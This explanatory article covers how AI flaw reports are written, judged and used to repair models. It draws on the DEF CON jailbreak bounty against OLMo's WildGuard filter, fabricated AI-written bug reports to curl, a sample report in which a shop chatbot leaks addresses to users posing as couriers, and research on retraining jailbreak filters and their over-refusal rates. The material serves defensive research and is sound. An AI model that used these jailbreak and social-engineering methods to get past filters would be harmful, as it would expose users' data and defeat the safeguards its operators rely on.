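An AI failure is often harder to reproduce than a software bug. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a prompt 30% of the time. Someone who tries the prompt three times has a 34% chance of seeing only harmless answers (0.7³), and might close a valid report. With nine tries, the chance falls to 4%. Reporters should therefore state how many times they ran the prompt and how often the model failed, and staff who can't reproduce a failure should state how many times they tried.

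OpenAI requires certain attacks on its agents to work at least half the time, which makes reports of them easier to check. An attack that just meets this threshold will succeed at least once in five tries about 97% of the time. But a failure that occurs once in 100 tries can harm many people if millions use the product, so a high threshold suits some kinds of flaws better than others.

Staff also need to know what the reporter was using. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several models, versions and modes, and which people can use on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product. Developers told the researchers they need the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it, and the reporter's location, because laws differ by place. Most of the forms they studied record only the model's name or leave the other details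 to an open-ended text box. If the company has since updated the model, staff may be unable to reproduce a real failure.

### Twelve forms, from seven fields to 53

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organizations and AI incident databases. The table shows five of them and FLARE-AI, which the researchers built. Some totals are ranges because certain fields appear only after particular answers.

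| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's vulnerability form | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI vulnerability program | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

A form with more fields takes more work to complete but doesn't necessarily collect stronger evidence, since someone could fill in many categories and ratings without showing a single failure. The type of flaw, its likely impact, the people it affects and the policy it breaks are all claims, while uploaded transcripts and screenshots are evidence. Steps to reproduce are partly both, since they let staff obtain evidence but also imply that the steps will work. The model's version and settings are neither, but staff need them to check the evidence.

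Some of the claims are also hard for an outsider to make. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability program, and sends reports of content violations elsewhere. A reporter who chooses the wrong category may send good evidence to the wrong place. Bettenburg and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary software, where reporters often could not tell which component contained a bug.

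FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both the reporters who wanted a simple form and the recipients who wanted detail. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other fields appear. The reporter can then send one report to several organizations, which helps when the same flaw affects several companies' models.

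Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found before. They noticed that some questions lacked an "unknown" option, so the designers added one. Without that option, a reporter has to guess, and the recipient can't tell the guess from an observation. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI produces more reports or speeds up triage.

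### What counted as proof at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty in which judges had to decide how much evidence was enough. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people prepared 200 reports about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. To win money, participants had to show that the system violated its documentation, which the organizers had deliberately filled with unachievable claims. The judges paid $7,400 of a possible $10,000.

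Most participants tried to get harmful answers past WildGuard, the filter meant to block them. Many submitted one prompt that had worked. The judges' most common reason for rejecting a report was that it gave one more example of a known kind of failure without showing a systematic flaw. A single success might be chance, or the only hit among many attempts. If a filter misses 1% of harmful prompts, someone who tries 500 will find about five that work, and a report containing only those five will look like proof that the filter is broken.

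The event's software guarded against this by recording every prompt and answer, so a participant could not hide 495 unsuccessful attempts. When the judges checked the data behind several reports, they found that it contradicted the participants' arguments. A complete record lets the judges compare the failures with the number of attempts, but it still isn't a random sample, because hackers choose prompts they expect to work.

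On the first day, the judges introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt and a $500 prize for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges had stopped paying for single ones by the end of the day. McGregor and colleagues still recommend small prizes, with limits. One security engineer began with single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges turned them down. After several discussions with them, he learned to demonstrate general failures and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

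McGregor and colleagues compare the judging to peer review and describe no fixed failure rate that a report had to reach. Judging was difficult partly because participants could not mark each answer as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their assessments in a text box. McGregor and colleagues call a labeling tool the most powerful improvement they could make. With one, a reporter could submit 200 labeled answers, and staff could check both the count and the labels.

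The exercise also showed why reporters should separate what happened from why they think it happened. While reading the reports, the judges discovered that the organizers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, instead of replacing the answer with a refusal. This setup made jailbreaks easier, but participants couldn't see it. A transcript of a successful jailbreak would have been accurate even if the reporter wrongly blamed the filter for failing to recognize the request as harmful.

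OLMo's documentation implied that the model was suitable for giving legal advice. Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that it readily gave such advice and invented some of it. The judges changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. This helps people who read the documentation but leaves the model unchanged.

### Reports of bugs that did not exist

The judges at DEF CON could trust their transcripts because the event's own software had recorded them. Most triage staff have to rely on what the reporter sends, and in 2025 language models made it easy to send something convincing but false.

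The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a talk by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. In May 2025, someone reported an attack on the way curl handles HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The report included a proof of concept, instructions for setting up a test, and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a running program. But the function named in the report did not exist, and the debugger session was fake. In the slides for a later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg adds that the reported crash never happened either.

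That report contained no evidence, though it filled in every place where evidence belongs. Debugger output pasted into a form is only a claim until someone runs the code. The same is true of a chatbot transcript, since anyone can type one.

Stenberg estimated that one in six reports to curl had once described a real security flaw, but that by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. If each report took three hours to check, the time the team spent per real flaw would have risen from 18 hours to between 60 and 90.

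The curl team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the team ended its bounty, which had paid between $500 and $10,000 per flaw. GitHub and Chromium responded to similar reports by requiring a working demonstration or by warning their staff about well-written reports that make no sense.

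Then the reports improved. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report since March had involved AI, but the curl team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. People from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. The poll was informal, but people from so many projects are unlikely to all be wrong. Better tools are probably the main reason, since ending curl's bounty could not have improved reports to the other projects.

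Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that AI-written reports are typically accurate, though much too wordy. A rule against them would therefore now exclude many real flaws. Curl's disclosure policy now asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. The security team for PHP, a programming language for websites, decides on a report only after a team member has read it and tried to reproduce the problem, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026).

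### When a real bug is not a serious one

Working examples have not solved the problem of severity. In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities, along with code to reproduce them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
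| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

About 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% were right to call it a vulnerability. The last report had the issue backward, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The curl team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the gap. But code that triggers a bug shows only that the bug exists, so someone has to judge whether it could hurt anyone.

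In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains that AI tools find strange combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. A chatbot that says something offensive after 40 messages of coaxing is a similar case. Even if the failure is reproducible, the reporter should also explain how an ordinary user would encounter it or what an attacker would gain.

AI tools also produce more duplicate reports, because several people run the same tool on the same code. The developers in Bettenburg and colleagues' survey did not mind duplicates much, and one said they often added useful information. Duplicate reports of an AI failure can be useful too, since each gives staff another case to test a hypothesis on. But staff can't calculate a failure rate from them, because people rarely report when the system worked.

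### Examples that are dangerous to send

Some evidence is illegal to possess. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a reporter who saves the image or attaches it to a form may be committing a crime, even though the image is synthetic. In Longpre and colleagues' comparison, only one of the 12 forms includes guidance about this. FLARE-AI does not accept such reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

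The usual advice to attach examples and measure a failure rate is therefore wrong for flaws that produce illegal images. Testing the hypothesis on new prompts could create more of these images, so the authorities may have to act on a description that the reporter cannot safely support with examples or tests.

Other examples are legal to send but useful to attackers. Since October 26, 2026, the curl project has asked people to report serious flaws privately but low- and medium-severity ones in public, where volunteers can help check and repair them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the less serious flaws, but says the team can no longer handle the volume alone. Private channels carry risks too. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a target for attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports.

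### Whether leaving out the exploit helps

Two PHP flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, suggest that leaving a working attack out of a flaw report offers less protection than it once did. PHP runs on about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of the flaws. A request that hit its memory limit at a particular instant could make PHP leave some data half-prepared, then use it as if it were complete. An attacker could use this to run code on the server.

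This flaw's history goes back to an outside audit in 2024. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the security team disagreed about how to repair it without breaking other software. Work repeatedly stalled, partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code. In 2026, researchers at the security company Calif built working exploits with AI's help, as Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*.

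Without an exploit, the flaw looked less urgent to the people who could repair it, but others could still build one later. A team that receives a description without an exploit should therefore be careful about concluding that none is possible.

On October 20, the day before the repair, the PHP team announced that it would fix two critical flaws. According to Redmond's *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026), the team gave their severity but didn't say what they were or which versions they affected. The announcement let website owners prepare but didn't show attackers where to look. But some attackers already knew about the flaws, and Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the repair, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

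Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that widespread exploitation attempts began soon after the patch came out. A patch works as a description of the flaw, because anyone can find what was wrong by comparing the old code with the new. AI makes the comparison faster. But the timing doesn't show that attackers worked this way, since demonstration exploits were already emerging as the patch came out, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. Whittaker says that website owners largely avoided a wave of mass hacks, so the day's notice may well have helped.

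The October repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including a gap in that repair. Attackers can use AI to look for similar mistakes and for anything a fix missed, as Stenberg has noticed researchers doing as soon as curl announces a fix.

A good description of a language model's flaw may be more dangerous than an example. If a developer blocks one jailbreak prompt, someone who knows the general method can write others. An attacker could also give a precise description of the method to a language model and have it write new prompts, much as GPT-4 wrote new failing captions for Tong and colleagues.

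The reporter should usually send both the hypothesis and the examples to the developer in private. A public notice can state which product is affected, how severe the flaw is and what users should do. It should include the hypothesis when people need it to protect themselves, as drivers would if their car missed stop signs at dusk.

### A completed report

The report below is about an invented online shop, Larkfield, whose chatbot answers questions about orders. A customer noticed that the chatbot had revealed an address to someone posing as a courier. The tester used the customer's transcript to form the hypothesis but did not count it in the results.

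| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot reveals a delivery address more often when the user claims to be the courier than when the user claims no role. |
| Policy it breaks | Larkfield promises to show addresses only to the signed-in customer. |
| Measured rate | It revealed the address in 42 of 100 conversations with the courier claim and 3 of 100 without it. The difference is 39 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 29 to 49. |
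| Sampling method | A language model wrote 400 different requests for an address, half with the courier claim. Before running any, the tester drew 100 of each kind at random. The tester sent each request once, in a new conversation about a different test order. Two people labeled the 200 answers without seeing the requests, and a third settled four disagreements. |
| Typical cases | A user says the label is wet and asks where to take the parcel, and the chatbot gives the full address. A user asks to "confirm" the house number, and the chatbot supplies it along with the street. |
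| Counterexamples | The chatbot refused all 15 courier requests about orders it listed as already delivered. In ten extra conversations, it gave the address to six users who claimed to be the building's concierge, so "courier" may be too narrow. |
| Steps to reproduce | Sign out, start a new conversation and paste in request 12 from the private attachment. Repeat this ten times, because the request worked in only 13 of 20 tries. |
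| Versions | Chatbot version 5.3 on Larkfield's website, in English, from Ireland, November 9–11, 2026. The tester did not try the phone app or other languages. |
| Severity | A stranger could find out where a customer lives. The attacker needs an order number, but Larkfield numbers its orders in sequence, so these are easy to guess. |
| Suspected cause, not tested | Larkfield may have told the chatbot to help couriers with deliveries. |
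| Already public? | No. The tester has told only Larkfield. |
| What is withheld | Larkfield receives all 200 conversations, the ten extra ones and the 20 repeats in private. Until it repairs the flaw, the public notice will say only that the chatbot can reveal addresses, without mentioning couriers or quoting any requests. The tester used invented customers, so the files contain no real addresses. |

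## Using jailbreak catalogs and other flaw reports to repair a model

Larkfield's engineers could repair their chatbot with the tester's examples. They would take the 42 conversations in which it gave an address to a supposed courier, write the answer it should have given in each, and train it on the results. They could also turn the tester's sentence into a rule, such as "Give addresses only to the signed-in customer," or have a language model write thousands of new conversations that fit the sentence and train the chatbot on those.

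Either repair could do too little or too much. The chatbot might now refuse all 42 requests but still give the address to someone posing as a concierge. It might also refuse to tell signed-in customers where their own parcels are going. Developers therefore need test cases they didn't use for the repair, including new examples of the flaw and ordinary requests the model should still handle.

### What jailbreak catalogs record

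Some catalogs store exact prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where users uploaded jailbreak prompts and others voted on whether they worked. *JailbreakBench* (2024) keeps fuller records for researchers, including each prompt, the model's response, a verdict on whether the attack succeeded, and the settings.

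A defender can run the prompts in a jailbreak catalog on every new version of a model, much as software teams rerun tests for old bugs. *JailbreakBench* also suggests using them as a first set of training data. Attackers can copy the prompts too, which is why many researchers hesitate to publish them.

Other catalogs list named tactics. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020, last updated in 2026) gives each technique an identifier, a name, a short description, dates and a maturity rating, such as "Feasible" or "Demonstrated." A defender can use the names to sort incoming reports and check a test plan for gaps, but can't run a description or train a model on it directly.

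Some entries are too broad to guide a repair. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* covers both adversarial prompts and changes to a model's weights. A filter that blocks certain prompts does nothing about altered weights, so the entry contains at least two failure modes by the same-mitigation test.

### Multiplying a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defender could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example of it. For each of six attack strategies, they prepared new attacks of the same kind and variants altered as an attacker might to get past an updated defense. They protected three language models with a filter, a separate model that reads each prompt first and can block it.

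A language model used each example to write up to 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. It had to summarize the example's strategy in words before writing each attack, so even this method turned examples into descriptions. The researchers did not test how much the summary helped.

Of the five uses tested for the new attacks, the most effective was retraining the filter on them together with an equal number of harmless prompts. This reduced the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average, and that of the variants by 93.6%, so about six of every 100 variants that would have worked before still did.

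The variety of the new attacks mattered. When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the new attacks, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded across both test sets. When they retrained it on repeated copies of the original examples instead, 12% did. Both training sets were the same size, so the improvement did not come from the amount of data.

In another method, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the known attacks, and a filter blocked any prompt containing one. With one example per strategy, this reduced the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold. But the pattern filter's performance dropped much more on the variants than the retrained filter's did. Testing only on attacks of the reported kind would have made the pattern filter look better than it was.

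All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable, and the retrained filter's increase was minimal. They measured this on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The test probably understates the retrained filter's increase, because that filter was trained partly on harmless prompts from WildChat, which the original filter had probably never seen. Moderation software had also removed inappropriate conversations from WildChat, so the test provides little evidence about legitimate questions on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

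Some of the generated attacks also asked for the wrong thing. One was supposed to ask for bomb instructions but asked how to build a device to warn a community in an emergency. Training a filter on such requests could make it block harmless ones.

The variants modified known strategies, so the study doesn't show how the filter would handle a completely new one. The approach also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues say it is better suited to failures that do little harm individually than to those where a single answer could be disastrous.

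### Keeping a filter up to date

A jailbreak detector may become less effective over time. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on data from the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Piet and colleagues retrained a jailbreak detector every week on its own labels, without any new human labels. This reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, and it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. If the detector labels an entirely new kind of jailbreak as harmless, retraining will reinforce the mistake. The researchers therefore added a monitor that checks whether a suspicious prompt can make a model answer other harmful requests. The monitor missed more jailbreaks overall than the detector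 did, but it caught some that the detector had missed.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) keeps its own catalogs of known jailbreak prompts and responses, and regularly searches for public datasets to add. It chooses datasets partly by their popularity, so a rare attack may take longer to enter the catalogs. Ming, Chen and colleagues also object in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) that a system that stores past attacks can store an attack only after encountering it, and is weak against variants.

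Ming and colleagues describe how the security company Sangfor updates its commercial filter. Each report contains a written description of the failure and at least 30 examples. When the report concerns a new jailbreak technique, language models derive rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to a stock of harmful and harmless requests. When it concerns a harmful subject that the filter doesn't cover, such as help with gambling, the models write harmful and harmless requests about it. The system also uses the description to check the labels. Each update starts with about 4,000 cases. The system keeps for training all those that the current filter misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the others.

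The table shows two of these updates, tested mostly on real customer traffic that the training had not used:

| Flaw | Harmful requests caught, before and after | Harmless requests blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6%, 98.9% | 17.8%, 1.5% |
| A new style of jailbreak | 97.4%, 97.7% | 66.9%, 1.7% |

The original filter already caught nearly all the harmful requests in the new jailbreak style, but it also blocked two-thirds of the harmless ones. A report containing only successful attacks would have left out this overblocking, and training on those attacks alone could have made it worse.

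These repairs worked on new cases of the reported flaws, but did little for other flaws. The filter's F1 score on gambling stayed between 52 and 60 out of 100 through three updates for other threats, then rose to 98.6 after the gambling update. After six updates, the filter's scores had risen on five of six general safety tests and fallen by only 0.24 points on the other.

Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The exception was an attack in a language that the models writing the training data were not proficient in. Of these systems, this one comes closest to using a full flaw report, but Ming and colleagues did not test it with only the description or only the examples.

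The comparison with *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) suggests one advantage of having people write reports. That system learns from prompts that look unlike its training data, and it can adapt after seeing only a few. It never adapted to the two kinds of misinformation that Ming and colleagues tested, because the requests looked ordinary. Sangfor learns of many such gaps from customers, who can describe a subject the filter misses even when the wording is ordinary.

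Defenders may not always need to train a model on jailbreaks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense whose harmful training examples were all plain requests, with no jailbreaks. It rejected 96.44% of attacks, and adding two families of jailbreaks to the training raised this to only 96.58%. Both versions refused about 10% of the prompts in a test of excessive caution. If other defenses can also learn to reject jailbreaks without training on them, catalogs of exact prompts will be more useful for testing repairs than for making them.

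### Training a filter from written rules

A developer can also write rules for a model's behavior before anyone reports a failure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic turned rules into filters for Claude. The rules list content to block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals, and content to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry.

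A language model wrote prompts and answers for each category, and software then translated, paraphrased or otherwise varied them. The researchers also gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and had it write new attacks, which is one way to turn a catalog of named tactics into training data. They trained one filter to check prompts and another to check Claude's answers as it wrote them.

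In a bug bounty, an estimated 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None got it to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

For a later version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and made the training data more varied. In automated tests with chemical weapons questions, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, including on techniques absent from its training. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

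These results are good, but the two strongest come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the practical version faced only automated attacks. Sharma and colleagues consider a list of permitted content essential for avoiding excessive refusals. The counterexamples in a flaw report could help a developer write that list, because they show which cases a rule should not cover.

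*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two classes of attack that could get past this kind of system. One reason they worked was that the answer filter checked answers without their prompts, so it couldn't detect some harmful ones. The researchers replaced the two filters with one that checks each answer together with its prompt.

Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one. The difference could be due to chance, since the old rate would have produced about four in that many attempts. The final system included further changes. In 1,700 hours of attacks on it, no one got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This time, the same system also had a low refusal rate, flagging only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Experts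 working outside the bounty broke an intermediate version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

A developer who had only a list of the successful prompts might have retrained the same two filters on them. Someone had to work out what the attacks had in common to see that the design needed to change.

### Seven sentences or a hundred examples

*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) directly compared repairing a model with sentences to repairing it with examples. One of the paper's models judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative and had trouble with slang such as "The tacos were the bomb." A developer could correct this by writing the patch "If food is described as bomb, then food is good."

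The system first estimates the probability, p, that the patch's condition applies to a review. It then combines two answers:

final answer = p × answer using the patch + (1 − p) × original answer

The patch determines the answer when p is close to 1, and the model keeps its original answer when p is close to 0, as p should be for a review that mentions police finding a bomb.

Patches raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2% on reviews with slang and from 93.1% to 94.5% on reviews that mentioned stars. In another task, deciding whether a text showed that two people were married, seven patches raised the F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9. When Murty and colleagues instead retrained the original model on labeled examples, the marriage task and the reviews that mentioned stars each took more than 100 examples to match the patched results.

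The model needed only 16 examples to improve on slang, but retraining on them damaged its handling of the same words in their ordinary senses. When the researchers tested those senses, the patched model still got all of them right, while the retrained model got worse as it saw more examples. It had apparently learned that "bomb" is a good word, without learning that this applies to food.

Text patterns also lowered accuracy on the ordinary senses, to 88.1%. Placing the patches directly in front of the review, without the separate estimate of whether they applied, reduced it to 70.1%. Current language models follow written instructions much better than this 2022 model did, but a developer who adds a rule to a prompt should still test it on cases where it shouldn't apply.

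Counting only the sentences understates the effort. The researchers read 10 to 20 of the model's errors before writing patches for each task, and they had to train the model on artificial examples before it could use any patches. After that training, the developer can add or remove a patch without retraining.

A true sentence can also make a model worse if the software applies it to the wrong cases. When Murty and colleagues used each of the seven marriage patches alone, six lowered the F1 score. One of these correctly stated that two people are not married if one is the other's daughter. It reduced the score from 65.5 to 50.7 because the system often misjudged when the patch applied. When used together, the patches worked because the system chose the one that best fitted each text.

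### Retraining on what testers found

Gao and colleagues repaired an image classifier using failures that people had found with the team's search tool, AdaVision. They took 30 descriptions of failures, covering six kinds of object such as lemons and brooms, and retrained the classifier on 20 images per description, 600 in total. For comparison, they retrained another copy on 600 ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

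| Test images | Accuracy before | After 600 ordinary images | After 600 AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images fitting the descriptions, from the same collection | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| New images fitting the descriptions, from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Related images that the repair might have harmed | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet overall | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The repair clearly worked on new images, including images from a different source. But ordinary images produced 9.9 of the 18.6 percentage points gained on the first test, and the flaw reports were probably responsible for the other 8.7. Without the comparison with ordinary images, a developer could have credited the whole gain to the reports.

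The third row shows whether the repair made the classifier worse at recognizing related images. The classifier had often labeled lemons beside a cup of tea as consommé, a clear soup. A crude repair might have made it stop recognizing consommé, so Gao and colleagues also tested it on pictures of the soup. They found no overall decline across 19 kinds of related image. The evidence is limited to one large classifier, six kinds of object and one round of repair. Smaller models may be more likely to lose abilities they had before a repair.

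This repair needed both formats. The classifier learned from the images, which the developer would otherwise have had to collect and label. The 30 descriptions helped people find more images with the same problem, and collecting new ones for testing would have been harder without these descriptions.

### How the wrong format leads to a bad repair

A false sentence sends the developer to the wrong cases. Suppose a report wrongly claims that the stop-sign detector has trouble with signs next to trees. As in the earlier example, it misses 25% of these signs, 28% of all signs and 60% of signs at dusk. The developer can afford to collect 1,000 new photographs:

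| Photographs collected | Expected number of missed signs |
|---|---|
| Signs next to trees | 250 |
| Signs chosen at random | 280 |
| Signs at dusk | 600 |

A developer who followed the false report would find fewer useful failures than one who ignored it. The retrained detector might still improve, since 1,000 more photographs of stop signs will probably help a little. The developer might then wrongly conclude that trees were the problem. A comparison with the same number of random photographs, like the one Gao and colleagues made, would help reveal the mistake.

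A bare list of prompts can lead to a repair that is too narrow. A developer can block every prompt on the list, rerun the list and report that no attacks succeed. The test will always give this result because it uses only prompts that the filter already blocks. Keeping some prompts out of the repair makes the test harder, but if all the prompts are close copies of one another, the test still won't show whether the repair works on variants. The reporter can help by explaining which parts of a prompt can change without stopping the attack.

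A list of failures can also lead to a repair that is too broad. If every example of a flaw mentions gambling, a filter can catch them all by blocking any discussion of gambling, even with someone who wants help quitting. Ming and colleagues avoid this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject, so the filter can't rely on the subject alone.

Sometimes retraining is the wrong response. During Anthropic's bounty, one report seemed to show a jailbreak that worked on every target question. Sharma and colleagues found that the filter had detected the harmful answers, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) after detection. Retraining the filter on those conversations would not have fixed the error.
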